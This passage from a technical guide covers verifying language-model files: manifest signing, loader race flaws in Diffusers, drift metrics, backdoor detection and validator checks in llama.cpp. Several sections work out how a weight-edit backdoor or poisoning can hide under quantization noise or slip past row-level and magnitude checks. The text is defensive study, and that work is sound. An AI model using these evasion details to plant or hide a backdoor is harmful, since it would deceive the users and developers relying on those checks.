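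The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard that avoids this problem. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one signature over a manifest that lists every file and its digest. The files can include weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets.

To sign a model, the software computes a digest of each file. It can process several files at once and split very large ones into parts. It then lists the file names and digests in a manifest, using a fixed order and layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest. It signs the manifest and saves it in a separate file with the signature and the certificate or other information needed to check them. Signing doesn't change the model's files, so the method works with any format.

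To check the model, the user's software first verifies the signature, because until then the digests in the manifest could have come from anyone. It then recomputes the digest of each file on disk and compares it with the one in the manifest. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, users can limit the check to the files they need. For example, someone who loads the Safetensors version of a model can ignore a pickle copy in the same repository.

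Red Hat demonstrates the check on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B, a small language model. Verification succeeds on the original directory and fails after someone deletes config.json, even though the weights are intact. A digest of the weights alone would not have detected the deletion, and it does not detect an edited graph either.

### Identities and a public log

Anyone who steals a private key can sign any model as the publisher, possibly for years. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how to sign models this way.

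The developer, or the program that trains the model, logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity and is valid just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the certificate and the signature. The publisher uploads the model with the certificate, the signature and proof that both are in the log, so users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

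The user has to specify which identity should have signed the model. Otherwise an intruder could replace the files and sign them under another name, and the signature would be valid. Checking for the publisher's identity will expose the replacement if the intruder has stolen only the publisher's password for the model hub, but not if the intruder can also log in to the publisher's signing account. The intruder's signature would still appear in the log, but somebody at the publisher would have to be watching for signatures it didn't make.

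The time of signing also matters, because a signature made at release would validate any change that an insider had made since training. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. An investigator could then compare the digests from both stages to tell whether the files changed in between. Neither signature would reveal a change made during training.

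A signature protects users from a distributor altering a model only if they check it, insist on the right signer and refuse unsigned copies. The Coalition's claim that signing "completely" eliminates this risk is therefore too strong. Even users who take these steps could get an old signed version from a dishonest mirror, as in Dhekne's test, unless they know which version to expect.

### Signing in practice

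Some model hubs have begun to use the standard. In the Coalition's guidance, NVIDIA reports that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it.

Hubs could also check signatures themselves. Sigstore designed its software so that a hub can verify a model at upload and show the result on the model's page. Relying on the hub's check would be convenient for users, but it would not protect them from an intruder who controls the hub or from changes on their own disks. The Coalition therefore recommends that users verify the model even if the hub has done so.

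Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", Help Net Security reports. A company should first use a signature to confirm that it has the file the developer published, then test how the model behaves. If there is no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

This order makes sense because behavioral tests can't establish where a file came from and can miss a backdoor such as Lazarus. Testing the wrong file also wastes effort, because the results don't apply to the model the company meant to use. But a signature can't replace those tests, since the original developer's model may have faults.

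### The gap between checking and loading

A check is useful only if the program loads the same bytes it checked. Several flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, show what can go wrong otherwise. The security company Zafran published them in 2026.

Some Diffusers repositories contain their own Python code, which the library normally runs only if the user has given permission. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that the library first downloaded the configuration and checked whether it asked for such code, then requested the rest of the repository separately. Each request fetched the newest version at that moment, so the two could return different versions.

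An attacker who controlled a repository could leave a harmless configuration in place for the first request and replace it with a malicious one before the second. The library would then run the attacker's code without permission. The 0.3-second gap between the requests was too short to hit a chosen victim reliably, but an attacker with a popular model could repeat the swap until it caught someone. If a repository had one new download per second, each swap would catch an average of 0.3 users. Users who already had all the files in their local cache were not exposed to this attack.

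Another flaw, which didn't depend on timing, was in how the loader found custom code. It added ".py" to a name that the user could supply. If the user supplied no name, the loader used Python's placeholder for a missing value, None, and looked for a file called "None.py". The earlier check didn't look for that filename, so a repository containing it could pass the check, and the loader would then run the code in the file.

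In version 0.38.0, Hugging Face fixed the flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani also advise users to request a specific revision of a repository instead of the latest one. They found a related problem in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. It recorded the revision at the first step, but some parts of the program didn't pass it on and fetched the newest code.

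A digest check can have the same weakness as these checks on permission to run code. If a program hashes a file on disk, closes it and reopens it to load the model, anyone who can write to the disk can replace the file in between. Requesting a specific revision doesn't prevent this, because the change happens after the download. A safer program reads the file into memory once, hashes that copy and loads the model from it.

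The None.py flaw also shows why a verifier should look for files that aren't in the manifest. An extra file leaves the digests of the others unchanged, so a program that checked only the listed files would miss it. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that hubs reject such additions. According to The Hacker News (2026), the Diffusers maintainers recommended that users who couldn't update immediately search local copies for unexpected Python files.

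### The cost of checking large models

The Coalition recommends checking a model after download and, ideally, again just before each load. Checking a large model takes a noticeable amount of time because the program has to read every byte.

Dhekne found that Modelstamp took 0.032 seconds to check a 10 MiB file, 0.326 seconds for 100 MiB and 3.334 seconds for 1 GiB, so the time grew in proportion to the size. Each figure is the median of three runs, with the file already in the computer's memory cache. At the speed of the largest test, about 307 MiB per second, an 8-billion-parameter BF16 model of 16 GB would take 50 seconds, and the original MiniMax-M2.7, at 457 GB, would take about 24 minutes. A slow disk or network could make the check longer, and a faster processor or parallel processes could shorten it.

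In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) moved hashing from the CPU to the GPU, the processor that runs the model. They report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the algorithm, compared with 34 seconds to save the model.

An ordinary SHA-256 calculation is hard to speed up on a GPU because each block depends on the result for the previous one, and a GPU is fast only when it can do thousands of calculations at once. Sentry uses a Merkle tree instead. It divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes them independently, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until one remains. A 16 GB model has about two million blocks and needs 21 rounds of pairing. A change in any block changes the final digest.

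Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer. If a developer claims to have fine-tuned only the last few layers of a model, a user can use these digests to confirm that the other layers match the original.

The fastest version of Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The highest figure was for GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 algorithm. If that was the run that took 26 seconds on the CPU, the GPU took about a tenth of a second. With SHA-256, Sentry's different versions were only 1.1 to 30 times as fast as the CPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that algorithm. The CPU also hashed the model as one sequential stream. A CPU program that hashed several files or portions at once, as the OpenSSF method allows, would probably narrow the gap.

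Sentry checks the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory, so it can detect a change on disk or during loading that an earlier check would miss. But it hashes only the tensors, so a user still has to check the configuration, tokenizer and template separately. The publisher must also have computed the digest in the same way, from weights in the same number format, because converting the weights during loading would change the digest.

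Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, also propose hashing on the GPU. The two Intel researchers estimate that checking a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes, which fits Dhekne's measurements. They claim that their design needs less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond at 1 TB per second, the low end of their estimate for GPU memory speed. Their figure is better treated as a target than as a result comparable to Sentry's.

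Spoczynski and Melara's main addition is hardware attestation. Modelstamp and Sentry both assume the computer doing the check has not been compromised, but an intruder who controls it could make the software report success for any file. With attestation, the processor runs the check in an isolated area and signs a statement about what ran there, using a key built into the hardware. Another computer can verify the statement without relying on the first computer's operating system. Spoczynski and Melara planned to use an Intel technology that would extend this protection to the GPU. Their paper listed faster hashing as available and attestation as a future capability.

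### The same bytes in different software

A program can load the right bytes and still produce gibberish. This happened with some compressed models under the faulty CUDA version, even though their digests would have matched.

Modelstamp's manifest therefore records the versions of Python and of up to nine common machine-learning packages. Before loading the model, the tool compares them with the versions on the current computer. It reports differences only in packages it classifies as relevant to the model, so an update to an unrelated package doesn't trigger a warning. By default, it warns about a software difference but still loads the model, whereas it refuses to load a model if the digest is wrong.

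Dhekne tested this part of the tool in 14 scenarios, saving a model in one software environment and checking it in another. In ten, a relevant package had changed, and the tool identified the right one each time, including a small scikit-learn update from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2. In the other four, either nothing had changed or only irrelevant packages had, including one case with six such changes. The tool correctly reported no relevant change in all four.

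These tests show that Modelstamp detects different versions, but they didn't measure whether the models' answers changed. The answers may stay the same in a new version, or change a lot because of something the tool doesn't record. Modelstamp doesn't track GPU drivers or CUDA, so it would have missed the CUDA fault. The nine packages it tracks don't include PyTorch, which limits its use for language models. The general method would still work for them if the manifest included the software that runs the model, its settings and the hardware.

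### After a legitimate conversion

A digest of the original can't confirm that a quantized copy is faithful, because even a flawless conversion changes the bytes.

The person who made the copy can sign it. That signature identifies who is responsible for the copy and lets users detect later changes to its files, but it doesn't connect them to the original. To link the two, the Coalition for Secure AI proposes signed provenance claims, in which the converter describes the process and lists the input and output files with a digest for each file. A user can then check the developer's signature on the original and the converter's signature on the copy, and confirm that the original's digest appears in both. Anyone who later fine-tunes the copy can add another claim. When the Coalition published its guidance, the OpenSSF software could sign a model's files, but support for these provenance claims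 was still planned.

Even a complete chain depends on the converter's honesty about the step that changes the bytes. Someone could start with the genuine original, add a backdoor during quantization and sign a statement that leaves out the edit. Every digest and signature would still be correct. The chain would identify who made the false claim, which could help an investigation and might deter some attackers.

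Rerunning the conversion could expose such an edit, but only if the user has the exact procedure. Without it, even an unaltered copy may differ in many bytes, so the user has to compare the numbers in the two models instead.

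## Measuring numerical drift from an original

*Numerical drift* is the difference in weights or outputs between two copies of what should be the same model. A user whose copy fails the digest check may still have a *reference copy*, a trusted original to compare it with. The user can convert both sets of weights to ordinary numbers and subtract the original, θ, from the suspect copy, θ′, to get the *delta*, δ.

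If every entry of the delta is zero, the weights are intact. Otherwise the user has to judge whether a harmless process could have produced a delta of this size and pattern.

### Harmless sources of drift

Converting a weight from FP32 to BF16 changes it by at most about 0.39%. Between 1 and 2, neighboring BF16 values are 2⁻⁷ apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves a weight by no more than 2⁻⁸, or about 0.0039. The spacing doubles whenever the numbers double, so the same percentage limit applies to all but a few extremely small weights. A converter that cuts off the extra bits instead of rounding can cause twice the error.

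Quantization errors are much larger. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, the largest of the 32 weights in a Q4_0 block is typically about 2.4 standard deviations from zero. A simple converter maps this weight to the last available integer, eight steps from zero, so each step is 0.3 standard deviations. Rounding errors spread evenly over a step have a typical size of step/√12, or about 0.09 standard deviations here. The L2 norm of the delta is therefore nearly 9% of the norm of the original weights.

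The same calculation gives these estimates for three common conversions:

| Conversion | Typical L2 norm of the delta, relative to the weights |
|---|---|
| FP32 to BF16, with rounding | 0.16% |
| 8-bit quantization (Q8_0) | 0.5% |
| 4-bit quantization (Q4_0) | 8–9% |

Real weights do not follow a bell curve exactly, and more elaborate formats choose their scales differently, so these figures are only a guide.

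Fine-tuning doesn't change weights by a standard amount. With Adam, the usual training method, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousand steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.01, which is 50% of a typical weight of 0.02. A thousand steps in random directions would move it by about 0.0003, or 1.6%. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, adds a low-rank matrix to some of the weight matrices and leaves the others unchanged.

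Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Averaging a fine-tuned model with its original halves the fine-tuned model's drift. The average of two fine-tuned models of the same original, with unrelated and equally large deltas, has about 71% of the drift of either one.

Computers can also get different results from the same calculation, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In BF16, the next value above 1 is 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. A GPU may add numbers in a different order on each run. Copying a file can't change its weights in this way, but a different order of addition slightly changes a model's outputs, and during training the differences accumulate in the weights. Different software versions can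 have the same effect.

### Ways to measure the difference

Each common measure of drift misses some kinds of change. In the table, ‖*x*‖ is the L2 norm of *x*.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum change | Largest absolute value in δ | Ignores how many weights changed |
| Relative L2 norm | ‖δ‖/‖θ‖ | Hides a large change in a small part of a matrix |
| Cosine similarity | θ·θ′/(‖θ‖‖θ′‖) | Ignores uniform rescaling and stays close to 1 under moderate drift |
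| Change per row or column | Relative L2 norm of each row or column | Misses a small change spread over the whole matrix |
| Effective rank | Number of directions that matter in a matrix | Ignores what those directions do |
| KL divergence | Difference between next-token probabilities, averaged over a text | Requires running the model and depends on the text |

Cosine similarity can make drift look smaller than it is. If random errors change a matrix by 10%, its cosine similarity with the original is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995.

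The user should search both files for non-finite values before calculating any of these measures, because a single NaN makes the L2 norm NaN, and a NaN norm can pass a check against a drift limit.

Rows and columns must also be in the same order in both files, because a harmless reordering of neurons would otherwise make it look as if a whole layer had been replaced. Before measuring, the user can pair each neuron in the suspect copy with the most similar neuron in the original.

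### Seven replaced columns

A figure for a whole matrix can hide a serious edit. Take a matrix with 12,288 columns that all have the same norm, *c*. The norm of the whole matrix is *c*√12,288. Suppose an attacker replaces seven columns with unrelated ones of the same norm. Two unrelated vectors of norm *c* differ by a vector of norm *c*√2, so the norm of the whole delta is √(7 × 2*c*²) = *c*√14. The relative L2 norm is

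√(14/12,288) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4%.

If an ordinary 4-bit conversion changed the same matrix by 10%, slightly more than the estimate above, the attacker's 3.4% edit would be about a third as large as the harmless drift. If the attacker made the edit and then quantized the matrix, the two changes would combine to √(0.10² + 0.034²), or about 10.6%, which nobody could tell apart from a slightly worse conversion. The edit is even harder to see over a whole model. If this were one of 100 matrices with equal norms, the edit alone would change the model by 0.34%.

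The edit is obvious when you measure the drift column by column. Quantization changes each ordinary column by about 10%, but each of the seven replaced columns has changed by about 141%.

The attacker replaced seven of the 12,288 numbers in each row of this matrix, so every row changed by only about 3.4%. A user who checked only the rows would miss the edit. Since a neuron's incoming weights are rows and its outgoing weights are a column, a thorough comparison covers both rows and columns.

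This example resembles the Lazarus edit of seven neurons. Zeng and colleagues advise model hubs to compare each upload with its declared original, because their edit makes large changes to a few weight vectors, while fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly.

### Checking the rounding

For a simple format such as Q4_0, the user can also check each stored integer by recomputing it from the original weight and the block's scale, which the file contains.

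This check doesn't require the converter's exact settings. In the seven-column example, about nine in ten of the integers in the replaced columns would be wrong. A correct conversion should produce very few mismatches, mainly where a weight is near the boundary between two integers. An attacker could also change the scale, so the user should check that the scale fits the largest weight in the original block.

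Some converters choose the integers to preserve the model's outputs instead of rounding each weight to the nearest value, so their files would produce many harmless mismatches. The check also cannot expose a behavior that someone built into the original to appear only after quantization, because a correct conversion would pass.

### A small change spread over every weight

An attacker can avoid large changes to any row or column by changing every weight slightly. The edit can still have a large effect because the changes can all push an output in the same direction, whereas random rounding errors mostly cancel out.

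Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and its weights have a typical size of 0.02. If the weights are unrelated to the inputs, the output has a typical size of √4,096 × 0.02 = 1.28. Now suppose an attacker chooses one input pattern, adds 0.0002 to each weight whose input is 1 in that pattern, and subtracts 0.0002 from each weight whose input is −1. This changes each weight by about 1% of its typical size.

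| Change to the weights | Typical size per weight | Effect on the chosen input | Effect on an unrelated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Attacker's edit | 0.0002 | 0.82 | 0.013 |

The edit is a tenth the size of the rounding errors and has a tenth of their effect on unrelated inputs, but it has more than six times their effect on the chosen input. If every neuron in the layer is edited this way, each row and column changes by about 1%. Quantizing the edited matrix then gives a total drift of 10.05% instead of 10%.

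The edit can survive quantization. With a step of 0.006, adding 0.0002 to each of the 4,096 weights pushes about one in 30, or 137, over a rounding boundary and leaves the other quantized values unchanged. Those 137 weights each move by a full step, so the total change is again about 0.82. The integer check would find these mismatches if the converter used simple rounding.

The delta's singular values, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, can also expose the edit. If the attacker edited all 4,096 neurons in a layer for the same input pattern, the delta would have one singular value of about 0.82. Random rounding errors of 0.002 in a matrix of that size would have a largest singular value of about 0.26. One direction in the delta would stand out, even though no row or column did. An attacker could make this less obvious by using several weaker input patterns.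 A LoRA update also concentrates its change in a few directions, so a large singular value does not prove an attack.

If the copy is a fine-tuned version, these tests may not help much. Legitimate fine-tuning has no fixed limit on drift, and a backdoor planted by training can cause drift that looks just as broad, as it did in the news classifier that Wang and colleagues poisoned. The user would need a reference copy made after the legitimate fine-tuning to tell the two apart.

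### Effective rank

Effective rank summarizes all the singular values of a matrix. In one common definition, the user divides each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares *p*ᵢ, then calculates exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ). Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Singular values of 9 and 1 give about 1.4, because one is much larger than the other. Reordering the rows or columns does not change the result.

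Training gives a matrix structure that random noise destroys, so adding noise should raise the effective rank. A developer tested this idea informally on six open language models with up to about 8 billion parameters and posted the results on a forum. Three of the models gave these figures:

| Model | Original | 5% noise | 20% noise | 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 362.2 | 398.3 | 409.3 | 412.2 |
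| Apertus-8B | 386.6 | 389.3 | 394.5 | 407.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 402.1 | 411.0 | 411.9 | 411.9 |

The experiment is small and unreviewed, and the post does not explain what the noise percentages mean or which matrices the developer measured. The figures level off near 412, about the effective rank of a completely random 512 × 512 matrix under the definition above, so the developer may have measured samples of that size.

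Four of the six models were within three points of this ceiling at the lowest noise level. The test therefore started with severe damage and provides no evidence that effective rank can detect a small edit. The developer also didn't test harmless quantized or fine-tuned copies, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

The results show why a model's effective rank must be compared with that of a reference copy. The original Falcon-7B scored 402.1, higher than Apertus-8B with 20% noise, so a user who saw only one of these scores could not have told whether that model was damaged.

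### Poisoning compared with recomputation error

One way to set a threshold for drift is to compare harmless differences with the smallest attacks that work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune or run a model whose weights they cannot see.

In AFTUNE, the provider divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. It gives the customer digests of the weights and intermediate values at each block's boundaries. The customer later chooses some blocks, and an isolated area of a processor at the provider's site recomputes them. Matching digests show that the provider hasn't altered the stored values since training. The recomputed results rarely match the stored values exactly, because the processor and the original GPU round differently, so AFTUNE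 accepts them if the relative L2 error is below a threshold.

Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on two language models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B) and two vision models. The errors in the recomputed weights were small but grew with the number of layers and steps in a block.

The researchers then looked for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a backdoor or make the model give a chosen wrong answer. To make the attack as easy as possible, they allowed changes to every weight at once and required success on only one example. Successful attacks still needed changes orders of magnitude larger than the recomputation error. A threshold between the two would accept honest training and reject these attacks.

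The paper presents the attack sizes as a lower bound, but they come from only one search method, and a better one might find a smaller change that works. The result is still encouraging because the gap was so large.

The gap between attacks and ordinary recomputation error disappeared in BF16 when AFTUNE checked the intermediate values from a provider's run of a finished model instead of the weights. Many successful attacks on these values were no larger than the error, so no threshold could separate them without many false alarms. Switching the calculation to FP32 reduced the errors by three to four orders of magnitude and restored the gap. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend FP32 as the minimum precision for this check. They also argue that a provider would rarely have time to compute such an attack before the customer expected an answer, but they don't treat that as a guarantee.

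The gap between harmless drift and attacks on weights may not hold for a quantized copy either. AFTUNE compares two runs of the same calculation in the same number format, so the harmless drift is tiny. Four-bit quantization produces harmless drift of nearly 10%. If, for example, recomputation error were 0.001% and the smallest attack were a thousand times larger, the attack would change the weights by 1%, far above the recomputation error but far below the quantization error. The researchers did not test their attacks on quantized weights.

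A user who can repeat the conversion can use a narrow margin again by comparing the suspect copy with a fresh conversion of the original rather than with the original. If the software and settings are the same, nearly all the quantization error is identical in both files and cancels out.

Drift can also go unnoticed if the customer doesn't check the right part of the model. In one of the paper's calculations, a provider tampers with 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights in a single training step, and the customer checks 30% of the blocks. If the blocks are four layers deep, the tampering affects at least two of them, and the customer has a 51% chance of checking at least one. With two-layer blocks, it affects at least four, and the chance rises to 76%. A user who has both sets of weights on disk can avoid this by comparing all the weights.

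### Finding a flipped bit

A user who knows that two copies differ may want to find out which change caused a fault. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes a tool that finds a damaged weight by running the damaged model and a clean copy on the same inputs.

The tool starts with the model's blocks, each containing one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. After each block, it calculates the cosine similarity between the two models' internal vectors. The vectors agree closely until the damaged block, then suddenly diverge. To allow for ordinary rounding differences, the tool first compares clean runs with each other and sets the threshold above 99.9% of those differences.

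The tool then compares the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers in the suspect block to find which one is damaged. It hashes the weight tensors in that layer, and if a digest differs, it compares the tensor's weights one by one until it finds the changed bits.

The researchers flipped one damaging bit at a time in the 8-bit weights of Llama 3.2 3B and also tested the larger Llama 3.1 8B. They tried five kinds of weight matrix in each of four blocks per model, and the tool found the fault every time. In three examples from the smaller model, similarity was between 0.81 and 0.85 after the damaged block and only 0.38 to 0.59 at the output of the damaged matrix. Replacing the damaged tensor with the clean one fully restored the model's accuracy.

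The researchers deliberately chose harmful bits to flip. A single flip reduced Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 61% to 3.2%. Their results don't show whether the tool would find a flip that barely affects the internal vectors, or a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test inputs.

Karamat and colleagues estimate that comparing every weight in an example model would take 1.88 billion comparisons, while their method needs 16.8 million. The second figure leaves out the computation needed to run the models. Processing even one token uses every weight in both models, so the saving is smaller than it appears and may not exist. They argue that moving and reading a complete original can be the bottleneck, but their method also requires running a clean model.

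For two downloaded files in the same format, hashing each tensor and comparing the ones that differ is simpler than running the models. It also finds every changed weight, including those that don't affect the results on the test inputs. Running the models is more useful when nearly all the weights differ slightly and the user wants to know where the differences begin to affect the calculation. The tests did not include that case.

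The tool has another mode for users without a clean copy. It strengthens and weakens each block's contribution in turn and looks for the block whose adjustment has an unusually large effect on the model's error. Switching off the damaged block raised the 3B model's accuracy from 3.2% to 51%. This mode can identify the damaged block, but not the specific weight or bit.

### Drift from faulty training hardware

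Two training runs can produce different weights without either model being noticeably worse. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues studied 15 servers that a cloud company had removed from service because they sometimes calculated wrong results without reporting an error. Tyagi and colleagues had simulated such faults in software instead of using defective machines.

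The researchers paired each faulty server with a healthy one and trained the same language model on both, using the same data and order of operations. The healthy servers always produced identical results, so any difference had to come from a hardware fault.

In the main pre-training test, the weights on the faulty servers drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones, but the training loss was nearly identical on all the servers and so did not reveal the problem. One faulty server matched its healthy partner exactly for about 450 steps and then began to drift quickly.

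The errors in individual steps were small. When the researchers reset the weights to the healthy values after every step, the worst error in the gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's norm. Some servers made errors far more often than others, but the weights drifted at a similar rate on most servers. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small error puts training on a different path, and that the training process itself then increases the difference between the two models. The amount of drift is therefore a poor measure of how faulty the hardware was.

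The team also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on question-answering tasks. They measured how often each model's answers differed from those of the model from a healthy server. For comparison, they trained another model on healthy hardware but shuffled the training data differently. The results for three of the tasks were:

| Task | Largest disagreement on a faulty server | Disagreement after reshuffling the data |
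|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 6.2% (excluding one ruined model) | 6.7% |
| MathQA | 42.2% | 56.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 17.4% | 18.7% |

With one exception, the hardware faults changed the models' answers no more than reshuffling the training data did. On all three tasks, the models trained on three of the faulty servers gave exactly the same answers as those trained on the healthy server. In the exception, the loss rose suddenly near the end of training on CosmosQA, and the model scored 0%, compared with 90.79% for the healthy server's model.

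A large difference between two separately trained models is weak evidence of a fault. To recognize hardware damage from the weights, a developer would need a second run with the same data in the same order and the same arithmetic. Someone who downloads the finished model has only the developer's release, which already contains the drift.

### Tests of common origin

All these measurements depend on the user having the right original. A repository may give the wrong one, and comparing a model with an unrelated original would show very large drift throughout. Cisco's open-source Model Provenance Kit tests whether two models share an origin.

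The kit first compares their configurations. If that doesn't settle the question, it calculates five similarities from the weights:

- the geometric relations between the token embeddings
- the distribution of the embeddings' lengths
- the values in the normalization layers
- the way the size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the cosine similarity of weights in a sample of matching layers

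The last of these should be close to zero for models trained independently, even if they have the same architecture. The kit combines the five into a score between 0 and 1 and classifies two models as related if the score is at least 0.70. The score excludes the tokenizer because unrelated models often share one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it misclassified four of the 111. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, its recall was 94.6%, so it missed about 5% of the related pairs, and its precision was 98.1%, so about 2% of the pairs it called related were unrelated.

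These figures imply three missed relations and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four or rebuilding its vocabulary. Such changes could explain the missed relations, but not the false match between two unrelated models.

The kit correctly identified all the ordinary fine-tuned and quantized copies in the test as related to their originals. It would probably also correctly identify a backdoored copy as related to its original. In the seven-column example, the edited matrix still has a cosine similarity of 0.9994 with the original. A high score identifies a suitable reference copy but does not rule out tampering with the weights.

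Even the evidence of common origin has limits. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Cisco and the company VAIL, used the kit's score to find the 15 closest relatives of each of NVIDIA's Nemotron models in a catalog of 184 models. Some Nemotron models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, according to their documentation. Qwen models made up 20.9% of this group's closest relatives, compared with 12.0% of the catalog. For Nemotron models that started from Meta's Llama, the share was zero.

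The scores fit the documented history, but Chang and colleagues caution that models can also be similar because they share an architecture or training data. They treat a high score as a reason to investigate a possible relationship, not as proof that one model came from the other. They also note that a high score does not establish whether a deployed model is secure.

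## Static checks when no original is available

A user without a trusted original can still use *static validation*, which means checking a model's files without running the model. The user can check whether the files follow the format's rules, whether the weights are finite and of ordinary size, or whether each neuron resembles the others in its layer. The first check is the most reliable because every correct file follows the format's rules. Comparing neurons is the least reliable, since nothing in training guarantees that they will be similar.

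### Structural checks

A structural check tests whether a file's metadata matches its contents. For a Safetensors file, the checker first compares each tensor's offsets with its shape and number type. It then sorts the tensors by offset and confirms that the first starts at zero, each later one starts where the previous one ends, and the last ends where the file does.

The final comparison detects downloads that stopped early and files with extra data at the end. LayerFault's *safetensors-trailing-data*, a tiny file made for testing scanners, has unexplained nonzero bytes after its last tensor. Such bytes don't affect the model's calculation, but they could hold a hidden program or message. GGUF files have padding between tensors, so a search for unexplained data has to include that padding too.

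Large models come in several files, called shards, with an index that names the shard for each tensor. A checker should confirm that every tensor in the index exists in the right shard and that no shard contains a tensor missing from the index. It should also reject duplicate tensor names, because one program may load the first copy and another the second.

An attacker can also exploit an arithmetic mistake in the checker. OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes such a mistake in llama.cpp before version b7824. Certain tensor dimensions made the size calculation overflow, which let a malicious GGUF file past the memory check. A 64-bit integer can't hold 2⁶⁴ or more, and results that large usually wrap around to smaller numbers. For example, 2⁶² + 8 numbers of four bytes each need 2⁶⁴ + 32 bytes, but the computer may record the size as 32. A safe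 checker tests for overflow before using the result.

Even a perfect structural check misses wrong constants, such as a changed rotary base, and edits that overwrite weights in place, such as Lazarus and PoisonGPT.

### Searching for bad values

A value check reads the stored numbers and rejects any that no sound model should contain, most clearly NaN and infinity. It also needs a limit on magnitude, because a flipped exponent bit in BF16 can produce either a NaN or a huge finite number such as 6.8 × 10³⁶.

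Almost any limit on magnitude would catch a number that large, but in FP16 the same flip may give only 1,311. A limit low enough to catch smaller errors may reject sound models, because trained language models often contain a few unusually large weights that they depend on. No limit on magnitude can detect a flipped sign, because −*w* has the same magnitude as *w*, so the two sign flips that ruined Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking would pass.

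The llama.cpp commit *add basic tensor data validation function* (slaren, 2024) added a check of tensor values. According to the commit message, the check is off by default when a model loads, but users can turn it on with `--check-tensors`. The quantization tool always applies it. Debian's May 2026 manual page for *llama-debug* still lists the check as off by default during loading.

The validation code in ggml first confirms that it knows the tensor's number type and that the data contain a whole number of blocks. It then examines different numbers in each format:

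| Format | What the check examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, FP32, FP16, BF16 | Every weight | Nothing |
| Q4_0, Q5_0, Q8_0 | The scale of each block | The integers |
| Q4_1, Q5_1 | The scale and minimum of each block | The integers |
| Q3_K, Q6_K | The top-level scale | The inner scales and the integers |
| Q2_K, Q4_K, Q5_K | The top-level scales for the weights and the minimums | The inner scales, inner minimums and integers |
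| Plain integer tensors | Nothing | Everything |

For BF16, the code clears the sign bit and treats the other 15 bits as an integer. Infinity (11111111 0000000) becomes 32,640, any larger integer is a NaN, and any smaller one is a finite number. Because the test compares integers, the unusual comparison rules for NaN don't affect it.

The check skips the integers in a quantized tensor. This is reasonable in a search for NaNs, because no integer can be NaN, but it means that someone can change any of them without failing the check. The check also doesn't limit magnitude. A Q4_0 scale of 60,000 is a valid FP16 number and passes, although it can turn a weight into −480,000. The flipped BF16 weight of 6.8 × 10³⁶ passes too.

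Other formats need their own rules. In E4M3, a common form of FP8, the highest exponent pattern also encodes ordinary numbers from 256 to 448, and only two of the 256 bit patterns are NaNs. A validator that applied the FP16 rule to E4M3 weights would reject valid ones.

When a user turns the check on and the program maps the file into memory, the loading code, *llama model loader*, validates the tensors in parallel while it loads them. If any are bad, it logs their names and stops with an error. If the program copies the weights to a GPU without mapping the file, turning on the check disables a faster method of transfer. The slower transfer and the time needed to read every weight may help explain why the check is off by default.

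The quantization tool always validates, so if the uploaders used an unmodified recent version, the MiniMax-M2.7 files that produced NaNs probably had finite scales. This adds to the evidence that the calculation overflowed.

### Validators that let a NaN through

A validator that rejects any weight with magnitude above 100 will accept a NaN, because NaN > 100 is false. The programmer can avoid this by having the validator accept a weight only if its magnitude is at most 100. That comparison is also false for a NaN, so the validator rejects it.

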